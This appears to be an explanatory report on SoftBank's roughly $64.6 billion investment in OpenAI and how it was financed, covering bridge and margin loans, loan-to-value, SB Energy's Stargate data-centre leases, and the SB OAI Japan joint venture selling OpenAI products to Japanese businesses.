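# SoftBank's investment in OpenAI and Stargate, and its effect on OpenAI's business in Japan

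## How SoftBank became a leading investor in OpenAI

SoftBank Group is a Tokyo-listed investment company. Masayoshi Son founded it in 1981 as a software wholesaler and still runs it as chairman and chief executive. Between September 2024 and October 2026, it paid $64.6 billion for about 13% of OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT. It also took the leading financial role in Stargate, a programme to build data centres for OpenAI in the United States. SoftBank companies own half of a joint venture that sells OpenAI's technology to Japanese businesses.

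Of the two listed companies named SoftBank, SoftBank Group holds the OpenAI stake. Its telecoms subsidiary, SoftBank Corp., sells mobile and broadband services in Japan and reports its own results under its own president, Junichi Miyakawa (SoftBank Corp., 2025). SoftBank Group held 40.1% of the votes in SoftBank Corp. at the end of March 2026, according to SoftBank Group's list of major subsidiaries (*主要な子会社および関連会社*). SoftBank Group buys OpenAI shares through Vision Fund 2, an investment fund that another subsidiary manages.

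OpenAI also has two layers. The nonprofit founded in December 2015, now the OpenAI Foundation, sits above an operating company, OpenAI Group PBC. A PBC, or public benefit corporation, is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. SoftBank Group (2026) dates the present structure to 28 October 2025, when Vision Fund 2 and other investors became shareholders of OpenAI Group PBC.

SoftBank and OpenAI have a circular arrangement, a set of deals in which an investor in a company is also its customer, supplier or landlord, so that money or demand passes back and forth between them. SoftBank companies own OpenAI shares, pay for its software and develop data-centre sites that OpenAI leases.

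### From the Tokyo office to Stargate

OpenAI opened a Tokyo office, its first in Asia, in April 2024. SoftBank Group began buying OpenAI shares that September and had spent $2.2 billion by the end of March 2025. The two companies announced Stargate on 21 January 2025 and a Japanese partnership on 3 February. On 31 March, SoftBank Group agreed to invest up to $40 billion in OpenAI.

When SoftBank Group buys newly issued OpenAI shares, OpenAI can spend the cash as it likes, whereas money for Stargate goes into buildings, power and computers for OpenAI's use. *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), which SoftBank Group and OpenAI both published on their websites, described a new company that intended to invest $500 billion over four years and would begin deploying $100 billion immediately. The initial equity funders, who provide capital in return for ownership rather than as loans, were SoftBank,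 OpenAI, the American software company Oracle and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX. SoftBank took "financial responsibility" and OpenAI "operational responsibility", with Son as chairman. The technology partners included Microsoft, Nvidia and Arm, a chip designer that SoftBank Group controls.

Much of this was still only planned. Construction had started in Texas, but the companies were evaluating other sites and had not yet finalised their agreements. Ten days later OpenAI invited firms to propose land and power for the project. The partners also did not define "financial responsibility" or say how much any of the four funders would contribute.

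Journalists reported two figures for SoftBank's own equity pledge, $15 billion and $19 billion, and the joint announcement confirms neither. The difference matters little for most purposes, because either pledge would cover less than 4% of the $500 billion target and less than a fifth of the first $100 billion. SoftBank Group gave no figure in *Toward the ASI Era*, a chapter of its 2025 annual report, but said it expected outside investors to help finance each project, which would keep its own contribution "limited relative to the total project scale". SoftBank's financial responsibility therefore seems to have been to organise the funding and pay a modest part of it.

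The name Stargate now covers more than the original company. On an earnings call in February 2026, SoftBank Group told analysts that it grouped its joint projects with OpenAI, and others led mainly by Oracle, under a single Stargate "umbrella". A spending total for Stargate is therefore a poor guide to how much SoftBank has invested.

### Why SoftBank Group bought the shares

SoftBank Group explained its reasons for investing in OpenAI most fully when it announced the $40 billion commitment. In *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025), it called OpenAI "the partner closest to achieving Artificial General Intelligence" (AGI), by which it means AI as intelligent as humans. It sees AGI as a step towards artificial super intelligence (ASI), which would far exceed human intelligence and which the company has made its corporate mission. In its annual report, it estimated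 that AGI was a few years away and that ASI would arrive within ten years.

The other reason was financial. SoftBank Group wanted to support OpenAI's growth and "capture the benefits of that growth in SBG's NAV". NAV, or net asset value, is the value of the company's holdings minus its net debt, and SoftBank Group asks investors to judge the company by this figure.

SoftBank Group sorts its AI business into infrastructure, models and applications, a scheme it carried over from its years in mobile phones. Stargate belongs to infrastructure, OpenAI to models, and the Japanese partnership, then provisionally named Cristal intelligence, to applications. SoftBank Group expected growth in each layer to produce growth in the others. The circular arrangement was deliberate, and SoftBank Group told its shareholders that it wanted to be on several sides of OpenAI's business at once.

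Son made a more commercial case when the company committed another $30 billion in February 2026. In SoftBank Group's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026), he described OpenAI as "a clear leader, with world-class technology and an unparalleled global user base", and said the money would also help in "advancing our own ASI strategy". These statements were made for shareholders on the day of a purchase, so one would expect enthusiasm. But over the two years they consistently describe OpenAI as both a partner in the mission and an asset that should rise in price.

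### The purchases, and a missing $2.4 billion

The March 2025 agreement valued OpenAI at $260 billion before the new money, or about $300 billion after it. SoftBank Group committed up to $40 billion but planned to pass $10 billion of that to co-investors. The first $10 billion closed on 15 April 2025, including $7.5 billion from Vision Fund 2. The size of the second payment depended on OpenAI restructuring itself, which it did in October. SoftBank Group's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025) reports that Vision Fund 2 paid the remaining $22.5 billion on 26 December. Co-investors had by then invested $11.0 billion, slightly more than planned, bringing the total to $41.0 billion. SoftBank Group put its stake at about 11%. SiliconANGLE (2025) ranked it as OpenAI's second-largest investor, behind Microsoft with 27.5%.

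SoftBank benefited from making the December payment at the price agreed in March, because a $6.6 billion sale of existing shares had since raised OpenAI's valuation to $500 billion.

The February 2026 agreement added $30 billion in three equal instalments, all at a valuation of $730 billion before new money. Vision Fund 2 paid the first on 1 April and the second on 1 July, according to SoftBank Group's *Execution of Follow-on Investment (First Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026) and *Execution of Follow-on Investment (Second Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026). SoftBank Group borrowed the money for both. The yen weakened between the two dates, so $10 billion cost it ¥1,588.7 billion in April and ¥1,627.3 billion in July. It paid the third on 1 October with money from a September bond issue, according to the Chinese business news site 每经网's *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026), which draws on the company's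 results.

| Date | SoftBank Group's purchase | Valuation of OpenAI | Stake afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 to March 2025 | $2.2 billion | – | – |
| 15 April 2025 | $7.5 billion | $260 billion before new money | – |
| April 2025 to February 2026 | $2.4 billion, probably employees' shares | probably $300 billion and $500 billion | – |
| 26 December 2025 | $22.5 billion | $260 billion before new money | about 11% |
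| 1 April 2026 | $10 billion | $730 billion before new money | – |
| 1 July 2026 | $10 billion | $730 billion before new money | – |
| 1 October 2026 | $10 billion | $730 billion before new money | about 13% |
| **Total** | **$64.6 billion** | | |

*A dash marks a figure that SoftBank Group did not give in its notices of these purchases.*

Without the third row, the purchases add up to $62.2 billion, $2.4 billion less than SoftBank Group's own total. The gap arose in the financial year from April 2025 to March 2026. *SoftBank profits soar to $32bn as OpenAI bet bears fruit* (Chiou, 2026) reported that SoftBank put $32.4 billion into OpenAI that year, but the April and December payments total only $30 billion. SoftBank Group already gave its running total as $34.6 billion when it signed the February 2026 agreement, so it must have spent the extra money before then.

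The most likely explanation is that SoftBank bought shares from OpenAI's staff. Clark (2025), in *OpenAI staffers to sell $6 billion in stock to SoftBank, other investors*, reported in August 2025 that SoftBank had recently bought $1 billion of employee shares at a $300 billion valuation and planned to join a larger employee sale at $500 billion. The totals match if SoftBank spent about $1.4 billion in the second sale, but that figure is inferred from the totals, and Clark's sources for both deals are unnamed people familiar with them. Employees receive the money when they sell their shares, so if this explanation is right, about $2.4 billion of the $64.6 billion never went to OpenAI.

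SoftBank Group nearly doubled its spending on OpenAI in 2026, but its stake rose by only two percentage points, partly because OpenAI had become far more expensive. At the 2025 price, $30 billion was worth about 10% of the company. The 2026 tranches were part of a $122 billion round that valued OpenAI at $852 billion including the new money, so the same sum bought about 3.5%. The round also diluted existing shareholders, reducing SoftBank's earlier 11% stake to roughly 9.4%. Together, the two holdings make up the 13% that SoftBank Group states.

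The higher price raised the value of the shares SoftBank Group already held. The company revalues its OpenAI holding every quarter and counts any change as profit or loss. On 31 March 2026, Chiou reported, it valued shares that had cost $34.6 billion at $79.6 billion, a gain of $45.0 billion. That value is close to 11% of $730 billion, the valuation at which SoftBank Group had agreed to invest a month earlier. Other investors accepted the same terms, so SoftBank did not set the price alone, but it supplied about a quarter of the money in the round that produced its gain.

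By this time, SoftBank Group was investing mainly in OpenAI. In *Fiscal 2025 in review*, the company's finance chief put total investments for the year to March 2026 at $44.0 billion, and OpenAI accounted for nearly three-quarters of that.

### The November 2026 round

Five weeks after SoftBank Group paid its last tranche, OpenAI raised money again at a much higher valuation. *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the company had closed on a first $11 billion by 6 November. Two investors told Reuters that SoftBank and MGX took part, and that OpenAI had originally sought up to $30 billion at a $1.5 trillion valuation. Enthusiasm for AI companies had cooled over the previous month. *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) cites a CNBC report that the total had reached $15 billion by 12 November.

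The amount of this that came from SoftBank is not public, and it is unclear whether SoftBank had paid anything by the first closing. *消息称 OpenAI 完成 110 亿美元首期新融资，估值 1.25 万亿美元* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of Bloomberg's reporting, listed the investment firms Coatue and T. Rowe Price among the investors in the first instalment, and SoftBank Group among the other investors in the round as a whole. Bloomberg's sources expected the rest of the money within weeks and a final total of up to $20 billion. OpenAI declined to comment.

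In its results of 10 November, SoftBank Group again put its investment in OpenAI at $64.6 billion and its stake at about 13%. 每经网 tied both figures to the completion of the October tranche, so they do not rule out a later purchase. On 20 November, EconoTimes' *SoftBank Shares Tumble as AI Sell-Off Puts Focus on $64.6 Billion OpenAI* (2026) still cited company disclosures showing a stake of about 13%.

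SoftBank's stake is probably still about 13%, whether it bought nothing or made a modest purchase. If OpenAI does raise $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, an investor that started with exactly 13% and bought nothing would end up with about 12.8%. Each $1 billion it spent would add back less than a tenth of a point, so SoftBank would have to invest around $9 billion, nearly half the round, to reach 13.5%.

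At the November price, a 13% stake is worth roughly $160 billion, about two and a half times what SoftBank Group has disclosed paying for it. That paper value is based on a funding round in which investors bought little more than 1% of the company.

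## How SoftBank pays for OpenAI shares and data centres

SoftBank Group usually pays for a large investment in two stages. It first takes out a bridge loan, a short-term loan from banks, and then spends the next few months selling assets, issuing bonds or arranging longer loans to repay it. Yoshimitsu Goto, the finance chief, said in the company's July 2026 review of its finances that it does this because the best time to invest is not necessarily the best time to sell something else.

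In the year to March 2026, SoftBank Group arranged $15.0 billion of bridge loans and raised another $49.6 billion from bonds and asset sales. The asset sales included its entire stake in the chipmaker Nvidia, which it sold for $5.83 billion in October 2025, planning to put some of the proceeds into OpenAI (Jiji Press, *SoftBank Group Posts Record 2.9-T.-Yen Profit*, 2025). The whole sum would have covered only about a quarter of the $22.5 billion it paid for OpenAI shares that December.

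### The bridge loan and what replaced it

SoftBank Group borrowed the money for its 2026 purchases of OpenAI shares. Its *Execution of Bridge Facility Agreement Primarily for the Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026) lists the lenders as JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs and the Japanese banks Mizuho, Sumitomo Mitsui and MUFG. On 27 March they agreed to lend up to $40 billion for a year. They took no collateral, so they were relying on the company's general ability to repay.

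SoftBank Group drew $30 billion in April and July, although the OpenAI instalments in those months came to $20 billion. The agreement also allowed general corporate spending, which presumably accounts for the other $10 billion.

The loan ran until March 2027, but the company cleared it six months early. It had already repaid about $4 billion when it announced, in SoftBank Group's *Early Repayment of Bridge Loans* (2026), that it would pay off the remaining $25.9 billion on 15 September. 日本時事新聞's *ソフトバンクG、4〜9月期は純損失7680億円 米国の発電設備の見直しで5972億円の損失* (2026), an article based on the company's November filing, lists the main sources of the money:

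- a new term loan of $11.87 billion
- $7.35 billion from a forward sale of all its shares in the chipmaker Intel
- a $5 billion increase in its loan secured on Arm shares

In the forward sale, SoftBank Group received cash immediately and agreed to settle later. Intel's share price then rose, and SoftBank recorded a loss of ¥321.9 billion on the contract but a gain of more than ¥1 trillion on its Intel shares.

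The September bonds, issued in foreign currencies, covered the last OpenAI instalment, so SoftBank Group cancelled the undrawn part of the bridge loan.

Apart from the Intel deal, SoftBank Group had mostly replaced one debt with others due later. Across all its subsidiaries, it raised ¥17.2 trillion between April and September 2026 and repaid ¥9.7 trillion. SoftBank Group's *Financial Report 2026* (2026) shows that interest-bearing debt had already reached ¥24.7 trillion at the end of March, up from ¥18.0 trillion a year earlier. These totals include borrowing by SoftBank Corp. and other subsidiaries for their own purposes, so the OpenAI investment accounts for only part of them.

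SoftBank's finance costs have risen quickly, reaching ¥790.7 billion in the six months to September, more than the ¥771.8 billion for the whole of the previous financial year. Some of that will not recur, because SoftBank repaid the bridge loan early and had to record all the remaining arrangement costs at once.

### Borrowing against Arm and OpenAI

The Arm loan is a margin loan, which means it is secured on shares. If the shares fall far enough, the lender can usually demand more collateral, and can sell the shares if the borrower does not provide it. Arm shares suit this kind of loan because they trade every day, so the lender always knows roughly what they are worth and has a market for them.

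In August 2026, SoftBank Group borrowed $10 billion against the OpenAI shares in Vision Fund 2. OpenAI is not listed, which makes its shares harder to lend against. Outsiders learn their price only when the company raises money or existing shareholders sell, and a lender that took the shares would have to find a private buyer, probably when other investors were also worried about the company. Lenders would probably protect themselves by lending only a small fraction of the shares' value.

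The size of the loan fits that expectation, because SoftBank Group valued its OpenAI holding at $99.6 billion at the end of September, about ten times the loan. OpenAI's value would have to fall by about 90% before the whole holding was worth less than the debt, although a loan contract can let the lender ask for more collateral long before then.

Goto had said in July that SoftBank Group might in future borrow against its OpenAI shares. He preferred such loans to selling shares, because a seller gives up any later rise in price. SoftBank Group now borrows against the OpenAI shares, which it bought partly with borrowed money.

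### Loan-to-value

SoftBank Group measures its debt by loan-to-value, or LTV:

LTV = adjusted net interest-bearing debt ÷ value of holdings

SoftBank calculates its loan-to-value ratio (LTV) using net debt, which is its debt minus its cash. Its policy is to keep LTV below 25% in normal times and never above 35%, and to hold enough cash to cover two years of bond repayments. The latest LTV, for 30 September 2026, is 15.9%.

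LTV can rise without new borrowing if a company's holdings lose value. A company with holdings worth 100 and net debt of 20 has an LTV of 20%. If the holdings fall to 80 and net debt stays the same, LTV rises to 25%. Starting from an LTV of 15.9%, SoftBank Group's holdings would have to fall by about 36% for LTV to reach 25%.

SoftBank publishes its net asset value (NAV) and loan-to-value ratio (LTV), which can be used to estimate its holdings and debt. Holdings equal NAV divided by one minus LTV.

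| 2026 | NAV | LTV | Implied holdings | Implied net debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March | ¥40.1 trillion | 17.0% | ¥48.3 trillion | ¥8.2 trillion |
| 30 June | ¥72.3 trillion | 13.0% | ¥83.1 trillion | ¥10.8 trillion |
| 30 September | ¥59.8 trillion | 15.9% | ¥71.1 trillion | ¥11.3 trillion |

Net debt rose in both quarters, but LTV fell and then rose because the value of the holdings changed by far more than the debt did. The most likely cause of these swings is Arm, the other very large holding, since SoftBank Group left its valuation of OpenAI unchanged throughout, apart from adding the shares it bought. In practice, SoftBank Group's capacity to borrow for OpenAI has therefore depended heavily on Arm's share price.

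OpenAI made up a little over a fifth of SoftBank's holdings at the end of September. If its value halved and nothing else changed, SoftBank's loan-to-value ratio (LTV) would rise to only about 18%. A general fall in the value of AI companies would be more dangerous, since it would probably lower both Arm's and OpenAI's valuations.

The 15.9% LTV somewhat understates SoftBank Group's debt burden because it dates from the day before the company paid OpenAI the last $10 billion, when the money still counted as cash. That payment alone would have raised LTV to nearly 18%.

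SoftBank Group's way of calculating LTV also lowers the ratio. In its 2026 annual report, the company notes that it excludes asset-backed borrowing from both its holdings and its net debt when it calculates NAV. Suppose a company has holdings of 100 and ordinary net debt of 25, so its LTV is 25%. If it repays 10 of that debt with a loan secured on its shares, it still owes 25, but subtracting 10 from both figures reduces its LTV to 15 divided by 90, or 16.7%. SoftBank Group did something similar in September, when it used the Arm and Intel money to repay an unsecured loan. The method is reasonable if the secured lenders can claim only the pledged shares, but SoftBank Group can still owe a lot when its LTV is low.

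### From a Stargate company to SB Energy's sites

SoftBank pays for data centres differently from how it pays for OpenAI shares, and the method has changed since January 2025, when the partners presented Stargate as a new company that would invest $500 billion. By September, in an announcement listed in SoftBank Group's *Press Releases*, they were calling it "OpenAI's overarching AI infrastructure platform" and adding five US sites. A platform in this sense is a collection of projects, each with its own owner and lenders, rather than a single company with shareholders and a budget.

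On SoftBank Group's earnings call in February 2026, an analyst described a venture owned equally by SoftBank and OpenAI, with $100 billion committed to 1.5 gigawatts of data centres, and asked how much of the money would be equity and how much debt. Goto replied that the details were undecided and that talks about the debt had not yet begun.

Much of SoftBank's building now runs through SB Energy, which SoftBank Group controls. It began in 2019 as a developer of renewable power and moved into data centres only in 2025. OpenAI (2026) announced in January that it and SoftBank Group were each investing $500 million in the company. SB Energy has since applied to list its shares on the stock market, and Renaissance Capital, which follows new listings, carries the prospectus text that identifies its three data-centre campuses and their customers:

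| Campus | Customer | Status in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Milam County, Texas (1.2 gigawatts) | OpenAI | Under construction |
| Cosmos | SoftBank | Under construction |
| PORTS-Pike, Ohio (about 8 gigawatts) | OpenAI | Construction not started |

Latitude Media's *Under the hood of SB Energy's IPO filing* (2026) found that none of the company's data centres was operating and that its only working assets were solar farms and batteries. SB Energy had revenue of $138.7 million in the first half of 2026 and a backlog of $430 billion in data-centre revenue that it had contracted but not yet earned.

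### How the Ohio lease works

The Ohio campus, on and around a former uranium enrichment plant in Pike County, is by far the largest of the three. Under the terms OpenAI (2026) set out in August, SB Energy will build, own and operate the data centre and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years. The eight gigawatts are the power available for computing, and the whole campus needs about ten. SB Energy expects to deliver the first 800 megawatts in 2028 and the rest by 2032.

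OpenAI starts paying for each part only when it is complete and available to lease, so OpenAI doesn't pay during construction delays. SB Energy has to finance years of construction before it receives most of the rent.

Power is the most likely source of delay. The first 800 megawatts can mostly use the existing grid, but the other 90% depends on new power plants and transmission lines. Another SoftBank affiliate is developing the 9.2-gigawatt gas plant planned for the site, which SB Energy does not expect to own. SB Energy warned investors that the plant had no financing and no construction contracts. SiliconANGLE puts its cost at $33 billion. SoftBank Group's *Launch of the “Portsmouth Consortium”* (2026) lists 21 companies, including SoftBank Group, that have expressed an intention to take part, but this does not oblige any of them to pay.

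Lenders also have to consider whether OpenAI can keep paying rent for 20 years. Nvidia, whose chips will fill the campus, has taken on part of that risk by agreeing to guarantee the residual value of the first 4.25 gigawatts, up to $105 billion. Under such a guarantee, the guarantor covers some or all of the shortfall if a property turns out to be worth less than an agreed amount. According to NVIDIA (2026), the company has an option to extend its role to the remaining 3.75 gigawatts. It is also investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy.

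SoftBank is therefore both a shareholder in OpenAI and, through SB Energy, its landlord, while OpenAI owns part of SB Energy. OpenAI also holds warrants, which are rights to buy more SB Energy shares at a set price. w.media's *SoftBank’s AI infrastructure firm SB Energy files to go public on Nasdaq* reports that these were worth $3.6 billion when SB Energy issued them in January 2026 and $5.5 billion by the end of June. SB Energy treats the warrants as a discount on OpenAI's rent and will deduct their cost from the lease revenue it reports, which will therefore be lower than the headline rent.

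OpenAI plans to pay the rent from its revenue and from "capital raised from investors", and SoftBank has been one of its largest investors. Some of the money that SoftBank pays for OpenAI shares could therefore return to SB Energy as rent. OpenAI would still get data centres that it says it needs, so this does not make the lease a sham. But a large backlog at SB Energy is weak evidence of outside demand, because its two customers are its parent, SoftBank, and OpenAI, which SoftBank helps to fund.

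### The loss in the autumn of 2026

SoftBank Group lost ¥1.12 trillion ($7.0 billion) between July and September 2026, its first quarterly loss in nearly two years. Analysts had expected a small profit, according to Dow Jones' *SoftBank Group Shares Fall After Surprise Quarterly Loss* (2026).

SoftBank took a $3.73 billion charge on orders for power equipment. Its subsidiary Silver Bands 7 had reserved factory capacity and ordered generating equipment for data centres in the United States, and had paid suppliers $9.48 billion by the end of September. The projects' requirements then changed, and the subsidiary wrote off $2.85 billion in advance payments it could not recover and lost another $880 million changing or settling contracts. In return, it received the right to discounts of up to $2.1 billion on future purchases over ten years.

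Goto said the company had rushed to secure equipment that was in short supply. SoftBank Group said the loss was unrelated to PORTS-Pike, although the subsidiary had been buying equipment for that campus and others.

The charge also bears on Goto's written assurance in July that SoftBank Group would finance data centres and power plants with loans that only the project has to repay, so that the group would in principle risk no more than its own equity contribution. Such loans limit what the group owes to lenders, but they do not protect money its subsidiaries have already paid to suppliers, which in this case was enough to make a disappointing quarter very bad.

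OpenAI affected the results more than the equipment charge did, because its value did not change. Between April and September 2025, SoftBank Group recorded a gain of ¥2.16 trillion on OpenAI, which accounted for most of its record half-year profit of ¥2.92 trillion. In the same months of 2026, it recorded no gain on OpenAI and lost ¥768 billion overall. The 2025 gain was more than three times the size of the equipment charge.

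Investors were already nervous about SoftBank, whose shares had lost about a third of their value in a year (Kageyama, 2026, *Japanese investor SoftBank Group sinks into losses as company's AI hopes falter*). The shares jumped by nearly 14% on 10 November, hours before the results came out, and fell by as much as 11% the next morning before recovering some of the loss. On 20 November, EconoTimes reported another sharp fall as investors sold shares in AI companies generally. SB Energy had been hoping to raise between $5 billion and $7 billion from its listing, but The Information's *SB Energy Considers Waiting Until December or Later for an IPO* reported that the sale might slip into 2027. Until it lists, SB Energy has to find that money elsewhere.

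### Can the gains outrun the interest?

Analysts were already asking about the debt on the February 2026 call. One told Goto that the loan-to-value ratio (LTV) was quite close to 25% after counting additional investment, and asked what he would do if it reached that level, given how much the value of the holdings could change. The same analyst mentioned a recent comment that the company had little room left before its credit rating suffered. Moody's had raised its rating to Ba2, two grades below investment grade, in September 2025, before most of the borrowing for OpenAI. SoftBank Group responded that the rating was unsolicited and that it had not obtained any rating from Moody's.

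The analyst's fear has not come true on the company's own measure, since LTV has stayed well below 25%, but the favourable definition and the rise in the value of its holdings account for much of that. The more serious objection is that SoftBank Group is exposed to OpenAI in several ways. If OpenAI grew more slowly than investors expect, SoftBank Group would have to write down its shares. It values them at about $110 billion, including the October purchase, so a 10% fall would cost it more than it lost in the whole July to September quarter. The collateral for its $10 billion loan would also shrink, and SB Energy's lenders would start to doubt its main tenant.

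Goto replied that SoftBank Group intends to "outpace the interest expense of debt financing through the equity returns". He pointed to Alibaba, the Chinese internet company, and to Arm, both of which earned the group far more than its borrowing cost.

OpenAI did not meet that test in the six months to September 2026, because the shares did not rise in value while the interest accumulated. If SoftBank Group adopts the price from the November funding round, which valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion, it will record a gain of about $50 billion, around ten times the whole group's finance costs for the half-year.

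So Goto is probably right about the returns so far, at least on paper. But SoftBank Group has to pay its banks and bondholders in cash, and a higher valuation for OpenAI does not provide any. SoftBank Group could sell its Alibaba and Arm shares on the open market once those companies were listed. Until OpenAI lists, SoftBank Group has to find a private buyer for its OpenAI shares, borrow more against them or sell something else.

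SoftBank Group held ¥5.0 trillion of cash and similar resources at the end of September, and paying for the October shares would have left it with about ¥3.4 trillion. A sudden shortage of money therefore looks less likely than a gradual strain on its finances, in which OpenAI stays private, its valuation stops rising, and SoftBank Group keeps selling or pledging its other holdings to pay interest.

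## What the partnership changed in OpenAI's Japanese business

OpenAI had a small business in Japan before SoftBank bought any of its shares. It opened a Tokyo office in April 2024 and made Tadao Nagasaki, the former head of Amazon's cloud business in Japan, president of OpenAI Japan. The air-conditioner maker Daikin, the online retailer Rakuten and Toyota Connected were already using ChatGPT Enterprise, its version of ChatGPT for businesses (OpenAI, 2024). OpenAI also gave Japanese companies early access to a version of GPT-4 adapted for Japanese, which ran up to three times faster than its predecessor.

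Local governments were using ChatGPT too. Yokosuka, a city south of Tokyo, had given almost all its employees access, and 80% reported being more productive. The city shared its experience through a network of 21 local governments, including Tokyo's.

Nagasaki planned to have 10 to 20 local employees by the end of 2024, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI opens Tokyo office and debuts custom GPT-4 version for Japan* (2024). An office that small could sell subscriptions but could hardly have integrated AI into the computer systems of hundreds of large companies. SoftBank offered to supply staff for that work.

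### The February 2025 agreement

On 3 February, SoftBank Group (2025) announced a partnership with OpenAI under which it would spend $3 billion a year on OpenAI's products for use across its companies. Those companies, including SoftBank Corp. and Arm, would get priority access in Japan to OpenAI's newest models. The partners would also set up a joint venture to sell a product called Cristal intelligence to large Japanese companies. OpenAI would contribute technology and engineering support, and SoftBank Corp. would second sales staff and engineers to the venture.

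Cristal intelligence would consist of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. Each customer would connect the agents to its systems and train them further on its data. SoftBank Corp. planned to use them to automate more than 100 million of its own workflows. At a results briefing a week later, its president, Junichi Miyakawa, compared ChatGPT to a car that assists its driver and Cristal intelligence to one that drives itself.

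The pledge of $3 billion a year, about ¥490 billion at the July 2026 exchange rate, was very large for a software bill. SoftBank Corp.'s entire cloud and AI business had about half that much revenue, ¥255.8 billion, in the year to March 2026, according to SoftBank's *Summary of Earnings* (2026).

It is also unclear how firm the pledge was. Miyakawa said at the same briefing, in remarks published by SoftBank Corp. (2025), that the parent company would spend the $3 billion while SoftBank Corp. would "pay according to how much we use the service". If the other subsidiaries also pay only for what they use, the total depends on how useful they find the products, and SoftBank Group would have to cover any shortfall or miss its target. Neither SoftBank company appears to have reported how much of the $3 billion it has spent.

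### What launched nine months later

The joint venture, SB OAI Japan, began work on 5 November 2025. SoftBank Group's (2025) launch announcement shows that the partners had by then changed the spelling of its product's name, among other things.

| | February 2025 agreement | November 2025 launch |
|---|---|---|
| Product | AI agents that customers could train on their own data | OpenAI's latest products, packaged with installation and systems work |
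| Sales wording | "exclusively to major companies in Japan" | "exclusively in Japan" |
| Availability | No date | Planned for 2026 |

The companies gave no reason for the nine-month gap. They may have been waiting for OpenAI's recapitalization, which came eight days before the launch and created OpenAI Group PBC, the company that became the partner in the venture.

The November product was more ordinary than the one Miyakawa had described in February. Its selling point was local installation and support for products OpenAI was already developing for businesses worldwide. This work can be valuable, but any large IT services company can do it.

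The wording on exclusivity is harder to interpret. The February version seemed to specify which customers the venture would serve, not to bar others from serving them. The November version dropped the words "major companies" and said only that the venture "is expected to" sell the product exclusively in Japan. That could mean nobody else may sell it there, or that the venture may not sell it anywhere else. In either case, the exclusivity covers Crystal intelligence, not OpenAI's technology in general.

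OpenAI's other deals support the narrower reading. NTT DATA, a large Japanese IT services company, became OpenAI's first distributor in Japan in April 2025, two months after the SoftBank agreement. OpenAI lists it as an authorised reseller of ChatGPT Enterprise in Japan. NTT DATA is also a large customer. According to OpenAI, it has extended Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and other work, to about 9,000 employees.

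### Who gets the profit

OpenAI owns half of SB OAI Japan, and C Holdings owns the other half. SoftBank Corp. owns 51% of C Holdings, and SoftBank Group owns 49%. Therefore, ¥50 of each ¥100 of profit belongs to OpenAI, ¥25.5 to SoftBank Corp. and ¥24.5 directly to SoftBank Group.

SoftBank Group also has an indirect interest in the other two shares. Its stake of about 40% in SoftBank Corp. adds roughly ¥10, and its stake of about 13% in OpenAI adds ¥6.5, bringing its total interest to about ¥41. The other shareholders of SoftBank Corp., which supplies the sales staff, have an interest of only about ¥15.

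Under the February plan, SoftBank Corp. would consolidate the venture, which means counting all of the venture's revenue as its own. A good year for the venture would therefore raise SoftBank Corp.'s sales by much more than its profit.

OpenAI could also earn money from SB OAI Japan before the venture makes a profit, since the venture presumably pays to use OpenAI's models. The partners have not published the prices. If the prices are high, OpenAI could earn a lot in Japan even if the venture only breaks even.

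### An investor as the first customer

SoftBank Group buys OpenAI's shares and has promised to buy its products, and SoftBank Corp. was the first user of the service that their joint venture sells. On the day of the launch, Iyer (2025) wrote in *SoftBank, OpenAI launch new joint venture in Japan*, on the technology news site TechCrunch, that such arrangements were "a circle of profit" in which the money eventually returns to the companies that spent it. A few days later, Loconsolo (2025) asked in *The circular money problem at the heart of AI's biggest deals*, also on TechCrunch, whether such deals create real economic value or only move money around.

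In Japan, most of the cash moves from SoftBank to OpenAI, first for shares and then for software. In return, SoftBank can get a share of the venture's profit and, much more importantly, a higher value for its OpenAI stake.

Suppose, for illustration, that investors value OpenAI at 20 times its annual revenue. If SoftBank spends $3 billion a year on OpenAI's products, that adds $60 billion to the valuation. SoftBank's 13% stake then gains $7.8 billion on paper, more than twice the cash it spent. Careful investors would put a lower value on sales to a shareholder, but they would need to know how much of OpenAI's revenue comes from SoftBank, and neither company appears to have published a figure.

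SoftBank Corp. cannot raise its reported revenue by buying from SB OAI Japan, because it consolidates that subsidiary and group results exclude sales between consolidated companies. Even if SoftBank spent the full $3 billion, that would be less than 5% of what it has paid for OpenAI shares. OpenAI would have to win customers elsewhere to justify its valuation.

SoftBank responds to the criticism by saying that it uses and tests the products itself before selling them to others. Miyakawa cited the iPhone, which SoftBank began selling to other companies after giving iPhones and iPads to its own employees and abolishing paper forms. He thought the same approach would be a "major advantage" with Crystal intelligence.

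This is a reasonable way to learn how to sell a complicated product, and a purchase can be useful even when the buyer owns shares in the seller. But SoftBank's early evidence of the benefits was weak. At the launch, it said the group had created about 2.5 million custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that users set up for particular tasks. A custom GPT can take a few minutes to make, so the number is better evidence of how strongly SoftBank encouraged its employees to make them than of how much the employees benefited.

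### The search for outside customers

In November 2025, SoftBank Corp. (2025) quoted Miyakawa as calling the joint venture "one of our promising seeds for growth". On 5 February 2026, OpenAI introduced Frontier, a platform on which companies can build AI agents, connect them to their data and control what they do. SoftBank's *Leveraging OpenAI's Enterprise AI Platform "Frontier"* (2026), published the next day, said that Crystal intelligence would use Frontier and that SoftBank was testing Crystal intelligence internally. OpenAI's Colin Jarvis, who leads the engineers it sends to work inside customers' businesses, praised "early deployments" of agents with SoftBank. He said they would increase revenue for SoftBank's core business and for the joint venture, but gave no figures.

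SB OAI Japan planned to send similar engineers to each customer to design the agents and connect them to existing systems, and aimed to start within 2026. In May, SoftBank's *Activating AI for Society* (2026) still listed Crystal intelligence among the services the company intended to make money from.

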